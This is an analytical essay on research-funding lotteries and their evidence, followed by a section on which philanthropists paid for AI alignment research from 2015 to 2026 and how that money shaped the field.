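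They also compare a lottery to an index fund, which buys the whole market and usually does better than professionals who try to pick winners. That comparison overstates the case for a lottery. Share prices already reflect what analysts know, so someone who buys at random benefits from their research for free. Grant proposals have no market price that reflects what reviewers know, so a funder who ignores that knowledge gets no benefit from it.

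### The cost of competing

Writing proposals takes time away from the research that funders want. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) reports a survey of leading US universities in which faculty spent 19 percent of their research time on proposals. Gross and Bergstrom used the economic theory of contests to study when the time lost outweighs the benefit of choosing better projects.

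In their model, each scientist has a project of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal is more likely to win but takes more time. A good idea is also easier to write up well than a poor one, which is why proposals help a funder to tell them apart. The scientist chooses the strength that gives the highest value of

(*v* + *v*₀) × (chance of winning) − (1 − *k*) × (research lost to writing).

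Here *v*₀ is the scientist's personal benefit from the grant, such as a promotion, and *k* is the share of the writing effort that is useful even if the proposal is rejected, because it sharpens the idea.

To see how the waste arises, suppose reviewers judge perfectly, grants bring no personal rewards, and a project that is twice as valuable takes half as much effort to write up to a given standard. Suppose also that the weakest winning project is worth 80 units of research. Scientists just below the line would give up almost 80 units to get the grant, so competition raises the required standard until the weakest winner has to give up the full 80 to meet it, and science gains nothing from that grant. A scientist with a project worth 100 gives up only 64 units to reach the same standard, for a net gain of 36.

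If a grant also brings 25 units of prestige, the last winner will waste 105 units of research to win funding for a project worth 80, which leaves science worse off than it would have been without that grant.

In a lottery, scientists compete only for a ticket. If 45 percent of applicants qualify and a third of those win, a ticket is worth a third of a grant, so scientists put in a third of the effort they would if every qualifier were funded. Gross and Bergstrom prove that a lottery admitting 45 percent of applicants is exactly as efficient, per funded project, as a competition that funds 45 percent, however few grants there are. But the lottery funds less valuable projects on average than a strict competition would.

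They cite one episode that fits the model well. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its main application form, but researchers spent more time on their applications. The grants were as attractive as before, so applicants had just as much reason to outdo one another.

The model is less convincing as a guide to how much a lottery would save. Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numbers on data, and in their main example the best project is worth only four times the worst, so a funder loses little by being less choosy. In the simple case above, a scientist with a project worth 1,000 units would need to waste only 6.4 units to clear the same bar. Reliably funding such a project could justify a lot of wasted effort by everyone else.

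### What a weak score is worth

Suppose a funder can support 20 percent of a pool of fundable proposals, and reviewers' scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with the projects' true value. If scores follow a normal curve, the top fifth begins 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The mean score within that fifth is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it, or 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40 standard deviations above the average. If value also follows a normal curve, the expected value of the selected projects is 0.1 × 1.40 = 0.14 standard deviations above the average.

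The expected value of a project picked by lottery is the average, so ranking is better by 0.14 standard deviations. If projects are worth 100 on average with a standard deviation of 25, those picked by ranking would be worth 103.5 on average. That advantage would disappear if ranking used more than about 3 percent of the budget.

The value of research projects is probably much more unequal than this. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of value follows the normal curve, so projects differ by multiples. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, a project one standard deviation above the median is worth 7.4 times as much as the median project, and the best 1 percent of projects account for 37 percent of the total value.

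To compare ranking with a lottery, we need the share of total value in the top-scored fifth of proposals. We model a project's value as *e* to the power 2*Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable that has a correlation of *r* with the score. If we weight each proposal by its value, the curve of scores shifts up by 2*r*, because multiplying a normal curve by an exponential moves it without changing its shape. At a correlation of 0.1, the shift is 0.2. The top fifth's cutoff of 0.84 is then only 0.64 above the middle of the weighted curve, and 26 percent of the value lies beyond it. A lottery that funds a fifth of the proposals gets a fifth of the value on average, so ranking does 26 / 20 = 1.3 times as well.

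The same calculation gives these results for other correlations:

| Correlation of score with log value | Value held by the top-scored fifth | Ranking compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 15% | 0.7 times |
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 times |
| 0.1 | 26% | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 40% | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 88% | 4.4 times |

The reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are about as bad at judging proposals as those in the first example, but here ranking is worthwhile even if it costs 20 percent of the budget. Most of the value comes from a few projects, so the funder mainly needs to fund those. In a pool of 100 projects, a lottery has a 20 percent chance of funding the best one. Ranking has about a 28 percent chance if the correlation is 0.1, and about a 46 percent chance if it is 0.3.

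Choosing projects at random is a sensible way to fund breakthroughs only if review scores carry no information about them, or if reviewers tend to mark them down. Advocates of lotteries often argue for random choice simply because breakthroughs are unpredictable. In the model, the lottery does better by about a third at a correlation of −0.1. The model also uses the same correlation for every kind of project, whereas real reviewers might judge ordinary work fairly well and strange work badly. Li and Agha's results suggest that better NIH scores do predict very highly cited research, but the results cover only projects that NIH funded.

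Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers, choosing the rejects with the best average reviewer scores would have picked papers 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than a lottery among all the rejects. If it had accepted only 1 percent more, the advantage would have been 10.7 points.

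Wang mainly tested the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel. Denmark's Villum Fonden has used one since 2017. A ranking that favored papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than the lottery. But as with the economics journals, these were finished papers rather than plans, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 percent of the rejects. An average percentile is also a poor measure of the rare successes that a golden ticket is meant to find.

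### Where funders put the draw

Funders have put chance at very different points in the process:

| Scheme | What happens before the draw | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, explorer grants | Reviewers draw up a shortlist | Everyone on the shortlist |
| British Academy, small research grants | The academy's fellows check each proposal against a quality threshold | Everyone who passes, about 60% |
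| Volkswagen Foundation, "Experiment!" | A panel removes weak proposals and picks the winners of half the money | The remaining proposals |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Panels score the proposals and a statistical model ranks them | Only those too close to the funding line to separate |
| Austria, 1000 Ideas | A board screens anonymous proposals and a jury picks the fundable ones | Every fundable proposal |
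| Hamburg, Freiraum | Staff check eligibility | Every eligible applicant, with peer review afterwards |

Drawing lots among all proposals above a threshold is simple, but a proposal that barely passed can win while a clearly better one loses, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. The Volkswagen Foundation's design, described in Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, avoids the worst cases by funding the strongest proposals first.

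The Swiss research funder goes furthest to limit the role of chance. It tested drawing lots to break ties in a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020, then extended the practice to all its schemes, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate proposals*. In 2022 it added a ranking model to help decide which proposals are really tied (University of Zurich Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*).

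*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that ranks proposals using reviewers' scores. The model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's usual severity and random error, so it can correct for a harsh reviewer who assessed one proposal but not another. It then estimates the chance that any proposal is better than any other. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each rival is better. For example, if a proposal has two rivals, one with a 30 percent chance of being better and the other with a 10 percent chance, its expected rank is 1.4.

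The model also gives a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover, and any proposal whose range crosses that line is a candidate for the lottery. Heyard and colleagues applied this to five fellowship panels from February 2020, which together could fund 32 of the proposals they had discussed. Three panels needed no lottery. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have used one to allocate two awards among four proposals, so four of the 32 awards would have been decided by lottery.

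That number is small partly because the ranges are 50 percent intervals, meaning that under the model, the true rank has an even chance of lying inside. Heyard and colleagues call this a "political choice" to keep the groups small, because lotteries are controversial. With the 95 percent intervals common in science, the ranges of many more proposals would have crossed the line. The Swiss method therefore requires the funder to state how sure it wants to be, rather than finding a natural boundary between what reviewers know and what they don't.

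### Who applies, and at what cost

The British Academy introduced its lottery in 2022 for grants in the humanities and social sciences. Applications rose by about 70 percent, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 19 percent of applications, up from 13 percent, and received 17 percent of awards, up from 11 percent.

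Applications might have been rising everywhere, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. Numbers rose in every group they examined, but rose most among Asian and British Asian applicants. (Emond works for the academy.)

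The lottery seems to have affected who applied more than how well applicants did. Asian applicants' share of awards is still two percentage points below their share of applications, as it was before the change. A random draw can't systematically disfavor any group, so the current gap must come from the quality check or from luck.

The 70 percent rise in applications also cut each applicant's chance of funding by about 40 percent, if the number of grants stayed the same. Gross and Bergstrom's model assumes a fixed population of scientists with ideas, so it doesn't account for a lottery that attracts new applicants. If each proposal takes less effort but far more people write one, the total wasted effort could stay the same or grow.

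The Hamburg foundation tackled that problem by holding the draw before anyone wrote a full proposal. Its Freiraum program pays for new approaches to university teaching, and about 280,000 people in Germany are eligible. In 2024, 6,033 applicants sent in outlines of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 names from the eligible applicants, received 461 full proposals, and funded 152 of them after peer review.

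Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, surveyed applicants to estimate the savings. An outline took about 11 hours, including collaborators' time, and a full proposal took about 72. They estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.2 million in total, or 8.4 percent of the €50 million on offer. Ordinary peer review would have cost an estimated €13.1 million, so the lottery saved 68 percent. The €13.1 million figure comes from a simulation based on how likely applicants said they would have been to write a full proposal without the lottery, and only about 16 percent of applicants answered that survey. Luebber and colleagues had also argued for this kind of lottery in *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first* before they evaluated one. But the saving would be large even if the estimate were well off.

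Women's share of applications rose from 41 percent to 45 percent, and their share of awards from 38 percent to 47 percent. This evidence is limited because the earlier system differed from ordinary peer review. In 2022 the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive, which presumably favored people who had time to write at short notice. The increase in women's share of awards was also only just statistically significant in a one-sided test.

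The main drawback of the Hamburg design is that the draw eliminated more than 90 percent of the eligible ideas before any expert had read them. The lognormal model suggests, roughly, that choosing the best 152 of all 5,792 eligible applications, instead of the best 152 of a random 461, would give about 1.3 times as much value per grant if scores correlated at 0.1 with log value, and twice as much at 0.3. But after the costs of applying and reviewing are subtracted from the €50 million, the lottery leaves about 1.24 times as much money as full review. Full review would therefore do about as well as the lottery at 0.1 and clearly better at 0.3. Teaching projects are unlikely to vary in value as much as the model assumes, which makes the foundation's choice quite reasonable. The same design would be much riskier for a funder hoping for a few great discoveries.

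Growing demand is pushing research funders toward lotteries. Villum Fonden drew lots among short outlines in the last two rounds of its program for unorthodox scientific ideas because rising interest had lowered the success rate (Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*).

### What the winners did

Austria's 1000 Ideas program, which began in 2019, offers the best evidence that a lottery scheme can change what gets funded. It gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of high-risk research. Anete Vingre, who works for the consultancy that evaluated the program, reports in *Funding high-risk research* that applicants' success depended less on their past citations, and more on signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work, than in the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary grants. The projects' citations also varied more widely. About a quarter of grantees said their project did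 not meet its original aims.

The lottery may not explain much of the effect. The program also hides applicants' names, asks for risky ideas and tells applicants in advance that failure is acceptable. Any of these could have weakened the link with past citations. A wider spread of results is good only if it includes more big successes, and Vingre doesn't report that the average was higher.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has the longest record, having drawn lots for its explorer grants since 2013. It chose winners from a shortlist by chance, so winners and losers should otherwise have been alike. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to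 1.43).

These results, often cited in discussions of lotteries, measure the effect of winning a grant. They don't show whether a ranking would have picked better projects, since nobody on the shortlist got a grant by ranking. They are also too imprecise to show that the grants did nothing, because the data are consistent with a one-third increase in publications. Still, they are a useful warning for funders who assume that their grantees' papers exist because of their grants.

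### Fairness, feedback and trust

People disagree about lotteries partly because some take fairness to mean an equal chance for everyone who enters, which a draw provides, while others take it to mean rewarding the best work, which a ranking is meant to do. In the Hamburg survey, 49.6 percent of applicants preferred the lottery and 47.8 percent preferred ordinary review. They liked the lottery because it meant less work. Only 35 percent thought it was fairer, and only about a quarter expected it to fund better proposals.

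Scientists are more comfortable with chance when experts have already screened the proposals. Wang summarizes two surveys. Applicants to New Zealand's scheme favored the lottery by roughly two to one, and scientists elsewhere rejected a pure lottery but accepted one that followed peer review. The applicants surveyed had all chosen to enter a lottery, though, so the surveys may have missed the people who objected most.

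In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram describe a small trial at the University of Leeds, an internal competition in which six proposals went into a draw for a single grant. Of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire, three said the element of chance had put them off applying. One was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score could beat theirs. A reviewer noticed that passing more proposals would reduce the chance for each. A reviewer who wants one proposal to win therefore still has a reason to fail its rivals.

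The Leeds organizers also planned to repeat the draw if it favored an already privileged group. But a draw that organizers can rerun until they like the result offers little protection against bias. A funder that wants a balance between groups or topics would do better to hold a separate draw for each.

Lack of feedback is a smaller problem for lotteries than it seems. Fang and Casadevall's version would leave good applicants without a critique, but the British Academy, which used to give no feedback, now tells unsuccessful applicants whether they failed the quality check or passed it and lost the draw. 虎嗅网 reports that some of them use a pass as an endorsement when they apply elsewhere. Bol suggested giving narrow losers this kind of encouragement.

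Public trust is harder to secure. 虎嗅网 reports that when the statistician Adrian Barnett's team suggested a lottery to Australian funders about ten years ago, one official worried that it would make them look as though they didn't know what they were doing. Casadevall and Fang (2016, *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*) agreed that politics was a major barrier, because agencies don't like to admit that their reviewers can't rank good applications reliably. Private foundations have fewer people to persuade, and public funders can defend a Swiss-style draw to taxpayers more easily because they can show that they put their effort into the choices reviewers were able to make.

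### Floods of applications and fit with the field

So far, lotteries don't seem to have attracted a flood of weak proposals, as they might if entering takes little effort. About 60 percent of the British Academy's applicants have passed the quality check in every round since the lottery began, even though the number of applicants has risen. Freiraum's reviewers said the full proposals were about as good as they had expected. Both findings depend on the reviewers' standards, which could have slipped unnoticed.

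Proposals written with AI could change this. The European Research Council's president said in April 2026 that panels designed for 50 to 150 applications were facing more than 250, and some observers blamed AI-assisted writing. The council tried to make rejected applicants wait longer before reapplying. More than 1,000 researchers signed a protest, and 13 days later the council withdrew the new limits for most of its schemes.

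A lottery before review works well when there are many applications, because the funder decides in advance how many full proposals it will read. But it also gives people more reason to submit low-effort entries, so it needs a limit of one entry per person. The Hamburg foundation excluded near-identical outlines from the same group.

AI could also make proposals less useful for judging ideas. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, funders can use proposals to tell good ideas from bad because good ideas are easier to write up well. If software can write a strong proposal for any idea, nearly every proposal will pass a quality threshold, and a lottery among those that pass will be close to a pure lottery. Applicants would waste less effort, but reviewers would need other evidence, such as pilot results or an interview.

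The philosopher of science Baptiste Bedessem has a deeper objection, which 虎嗅网 also describes. He argues that a project's value depends on the methods it relies on, the problems it answers and whether the field is ready to use the results, and that a random draw ignores these factors, which an expert could consider. This is a strong argument against a pure lottery but a weaker one against a partial lottery, where reviewers can consider the same factors when they decide which proposals enter the draw. The objection then matters only if reviewers' finer judgments about these factors also predict which of the remaining proposals are more valuable.

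Bedessem's point is more damaging to lotteries when projects depend on one another. Suppose ten fundable proposals would all build the same measuring tool and ten others would use it. A draw for five grants has about a one in sixty chance of choosing only projects that build the tool, and the same chance of choosing only projects that need it. A program officer would avoid both outcomes. In a new field, however, projects have less existing knowledge to fit, and experts who insist on fit may reject work that would have changed the field.

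### Testing for better science

The trials give reasonable evidence that lotteries can attract more applicants, and that a draw before review saves a lot of work. Many researchers will accept a draw if experts have screened the proposals. But no trial has shown that lotteries lead to better or worse science. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked out what it would take to test this.

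In one example, a British health research funder would randomly assign fundable proposals either to a lottery or to its usual committee, and later compare how much the funded projects benefited patients. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 264 funded projects. If the funder accepts one proposal in five, that requires 1,320 proposals. At 180 suitable proposals a year, awarding the grants would take more than seven years. Results would take another decade, for a total of about 17 years.

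Even this is optimistic, because in the first worked example above, which had the same success rate of one in five, ranking beat the lottery by only 0.14 standard deviations. The sample a trial needs grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference that small would take about eight times as many proposals, and the same funder would have to award grants for 60 years to reach that number.

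Stafford and colleagues suggest that funders pool their trials and look for cheaper methods. One such method is a "shadow" experiment, in which a committee chooses grantees as usual while researchers calculate whom a lottery would probably have chosen. This can show how a lottery would change the mix of grantees, but not what the unfunded projects would have achieved. Pooling trials requires funders to measure the same things. *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session* (Stafford, 2025) describes work on a standard list of outcomes, including the number of applications, the quality of projects and the time people spend.

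A funder that already runs a lottery could learn more from it at little cost. It could ask reviewers to score every proposal that passes, draw the winners without using the scores, and compare the scores with the projects' results some years later. Low-scoring proposals could win as easily as high-scoring ones, so this would avoid the range restriction within the fundable group that distorts studies of NIH's grants. About 110 funded projects would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, the level at which ranking doubled the value of the grants in the skewed example. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take roughly 1,000.

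## AI alignment: who paid for which research, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, philanthropists have paid for much of the alignment research done outside AI companies. Most of their money has come from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. If early money shapes a field, we should see its effect here. But that effect is hard to isolate, because language models improved enormously over the same years and might have pushed the field in the same direction whoever paid for the research.

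Most funders report their spending on "AI safety", which includes alignment, security, preventing misuse and some policy work. The totals below therefore overstate spending on alignment alone.

### From $7 million to $1 billion a year

A few people worked on the problem before it had much funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 events in the field's history, starts in 2005, when the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to AI risk. MIRI took up mathematical research in 2013. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico. Later that year it gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk.

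Open Philanthropy entered the field in the same year. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to help at the time. The foundation therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and knowingly backed people who disagreed with one another. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's technical work. It also gave $5.6 million to Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

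Open Philanthropy's largest early grant was $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017, which was 69 percent of the foundation's technical safety spending that year. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's backers had already announced pledges of $1 billion, so OpenAI would have existed anyway, and Open Philanthropy presumably valued the board seat more than the research. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argues that OpenAI has since put capabilities ahead of safety, and that anyone should have expected this from a company that stood to make huge profits. If so, the seat didn't achieve much. But OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, and the outcome was harder to predict then than it looks now.

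For a time, a single person at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on technical safety grants. Then in early 2025 the foundation issued a call for proposals worth about $40 million, and its spending has risen very quickly since. The first four figures in this table come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety* and the rest from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | What the figure covers |
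|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Technical safety |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Technical safety |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | Technical safety, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical safety |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |

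In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

### One donor in several funds

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. It puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $409 million because it adds up two whole funds. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which brings the 2025 total for all the listed funders to about $508 million, 69 percent of it from Coefficient. That is a larger share than the MacArthur Foundation had of nuclear philanthropy before it left that field.

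The expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's spending nearly triples, but its share falls to 54 percent, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and other funders are entering the field or giving more. These figures are rough. Some money is counted twice, several of the amounts are plans, and the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by November 1.

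Coefficient's share of funding understates how much the field depends on Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long the second-largest funder, used to rely on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. But Moskovitz paid for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. He is also one of the first donors to a new fund, Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now also makes grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025.

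These funds have their own evaluators, so a researcher whom Coefficient turns down can get a second opinion. But several of the funds would shrink at once if Moskovitz lost interest or lost his fortune. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* similarly complained that it was unhealthy for most people's funding to come directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter did think Open Philanthropy tried hard not to abuse its position, for example by giving final grants to groups it stopped supporting.

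The field has already lost one big donor without warning. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, to AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, and some grantees had to give money back.

### From $143,000 to $160 million

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far followed a smaller one from other funders. In August 2023 four people with regranting budgets on Manifund gave $143,000 to a new group called Timaeus. They included Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship for new alignment researchers. Timaeus uses a branch of mathematics to study how a model's training data and design determine its behavior in new situations. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1.56 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating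 Expenses*.

Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that does mathematical and other rigorous alignment research. In July 2026 Coefficient awarded Resolution a grant of up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far.

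Manifund treats the 2023 grant as if it had bought shares in a start-up. By that measure, the $143,000 has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting program has cost in total. The comparison makes sense if the amount a later funder pays is a good estimate of value, as a share price might be. But a grant is a cost, and if Resolution's research fails, Coefficient will have lost $160 million and the early stake will have been worth nothing.

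The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrantors. The $7.6 million is about 5 percent of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution. If Timaeus had a 50 percent chance of finding another first donor within a few months, the regrantors should claim about half of the $7.6 million. They might deserve even less, because Irving leads Resolution and might have raised much of the grant without Timaeus. Manifund also picked this case from several years of grants because it turned out well.

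Still, we would expect early money to work roughly like this. Among Dutch applicants near the funding line, winning one early grant about doubled the research money they received later. Timaeus's first grant was tiny by Coefficient's standards. Its second was 11 times as large, and it then got a share of a third that was 100 times as large as the second. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for regranting, so people chosen by four regrantors in 2023 may now help choose others.

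### Who started which topic

If funders set the field's problems, we should find topics that became popular after a foundation began paying for them. These are five of the main areas, with dates mostly from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*:

| Research area | Early work | Who began it | Role of philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of ideal agents | MIRI, from 2013 | Independent researchers | Open Philanthropy joined other donors in 2016 |
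| Training models on human preferences | Papers of 2016 and 2017 | Researchers at AI laboratories | $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, too late to have started it |
| Interpretability (finding out what happens inside models) | Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020, then Anthropic | Researchers at AI companies | Some grants, mostly later |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | ARC Evals, 2022, and Apollo Research, 2023 | Nonprofits | Early grants, before governments joined |
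| Controlling models that may be misaligned | Redwood Research, by 2023 | A nonprofit | Large grants from 2021 |

Researchers inside or outside companies began all five. Redwood provides the best evidence of a funder's influence. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and the FTX fund added $6.6 million. Redwood did not have a formal agenda on control until 2023, so the donors paid for about two years of looking for a subject. They chose the researchers and let them choose the problem, which is also how Eric Wanner described his part in behavioral economics.

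Lack of money can't be the main reason mathematical theory declined. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once large language models arrived. But in 2021 two cryptocurrency donors together gave MIRI nearly $20 million, enough to pay for years of theory without Open Philanthropy. MIRI still turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

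### Counting grants and papers

The same database sorts $763.6 million of grants by topic. Field-building is by far the largest category, at $326.1 million, although that includes large government programs. Testing got $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability got only $1.04 million, and according to the database, there are about 37 times as many interpretability papers as that funding would predict.

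That conclusion is wrong because the grant figure is far too low. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave one research group, EleutherAI, $2.6 million for interpretability, which is more than double the supposed total. The figures for testing are also incomplete. They show no grants before 2024, but Manifund reports that Apollo Research had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Manifund's own regrantors gave it $335,000 in late 2023. Many grants also support whole organizations that work on several topics, so they are hard to assign to any one topic. We can't use these data to rank technical topics by funding.

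The counts of papers are more useful. They come from keyword searches of preprints:

| Year | AI safety papers | Interpretability papers | Interpretability papers per 100 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 20 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 19 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 14 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 12 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 17 |

The two columns come from separate searches, so the last column shows a trend, not an exact share. Interpretability grew about as fast as the rest of the field, so its share stayed roughly the same.

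Published work as a whole grew sixfold between 2021 and 2024. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy's technical spending fell from $81.7 million to about $50 million. The 2021 figure includes grants that lasted several years, and papers can appear long after the money arrives, so we shouldn't read too much into the fall. But it is difficult to credit one foundation with growth on that scale when its own technical budget was not growing. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds that American universities and companies lead the published work. (ETO belongs to a Georgetown University center that Open Philanthropy founded with $55 million in 2019, so even some of the field's statistics depend on its largest funder.)

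Fellowships show what newcomers work on, which should reveal a funder's preferences sooner than papers do, but the evidence is thin. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's note from 2024, estimates that about half of the technical research in the MATS program was basic work, such as interpretability, testing and theory, and half was applied work, such as oversight and control. The donor gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a different fellowship, because it supported more speculative research. By another informal estimate, more than 80 percent of full-time safety researchers run experiments and the rest do theory. Fellows therefore seem to work on much the same mix of topics as everyone else. Counting their projects each year and comparing the counts with the dates of large grants would be a much better test.

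### What the 2025 call favored

A funder can leave the problems alone and still influence the methods. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is unusually open about what the foundation wanted. It listed 21 research areas, marked its favorites, and marked others where it would be harder to persuade:

| Group of areas | Areas | Favorites | Harder to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing safety measures | 5 | 4 | 0 |
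| Studying deception and other sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Looking inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory that could justify trusting a model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual work, and new long shots | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight favorites were in the first two groups, which mostly involve experiments on existing language models. Open Philanthropy held conceptual work and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems to a higher standard. It admitted that the list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew and did not claim those areas were objectively the most important.

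As with Warren Weaver's support for proteins, the foundation funded a preference that already existed. Alignment researchers had turned to experiments on large neural networks around 2020 and 2021, several years before the call. A young researcher choosing between theory and experiments in 2025 would have had better odds with experiments, so the call probably strengthened the trend. It is hard to say how much, because applicants can describe their existing work in the language of a call, as NIH's applicants can.

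The call also shows that the foundation wanted theory, at least in principle. The foundation warned that many current safety techniques would probably fail on systems much more capable than people, and asked for fundamental research that might stay useful for longer. A year later, there was an argument about the size of its grants for that kind of work.

### The people Coefficient pays to bring in

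Coefficient's influence on networks is easier to see. It pays for training, career changes, new organizations and many of the places where alignment researchers work. In September 2026 it handed its career-change program to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. By November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. With grants that small, one funder can support a large share of a generation of newcomers for less than the amount of Redwood's last renewal.

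The donors' network is also self-reinforcing. Joel Becker became a part-time regrantor on Manifund in 2023 and funded early work by the consciousness researcher Rob Long. By 2025, Becker was on the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Long went on to found an organization that has raised more than $2 million. Manifund presents this as a success, and it probably is, because Becker noticed someone a busy foundation had no particular reason to find.

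Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the drawbacks of a community that young researchers don't have to leave to get training, funding and an audience. Many publish their own work because journals are too slow for people who expect human-level AI within a few years. Such a community can settle on standards quickly, but it may fail to notice that outsiders would reject some of its work, just as the small group that ran behavioral economics could ignore Herbert Simon's followers.

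We can't tell from this how many of these people would have joined the field anyway. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone interested in computing could see that AI mattered, and AI companies were hiring safety researchers. A funder could find out by comparing applicants who narrowly won a training grant with those who narrowly missed one. If most of those who missed were working in alignment three years later, the grants mainly made it easier for people to do what they had already chosen to do.

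### Does funding discourage ambition?

In 2026 researchers argued about this on the forum LessWrong. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious research that had not succeeded, and complained that jobs and funding were biased against such work. Braun used "ambitious" to mean attempts at fundamental problems whose solution would greatly improve our ability to control AI. These projects rarely have short-term milestones, so grantmakers have little to judge them by. They also pay badly compared with the alternatives. Braun guessed that one independent theorist could earn ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

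A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that Coefficient had granted around $40 million over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund had spent in 2025, and about 11 percent of what Coefficient committed that year. The grantmaker did not think this settled the argument, and said Coefficient wanted to spend more on such work.

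The $40 million can't include all of Resolution's grant. Adding only the part that is certain brings the total to about $148 million, so the complaint that Coefficient neglected mathematical alignment research is hard to defend for 2026. It fits the 2025 call better. It may also still apply to people with strange new ideas, since Resolution is a well-connected team working in recognizable branches of mathematics.

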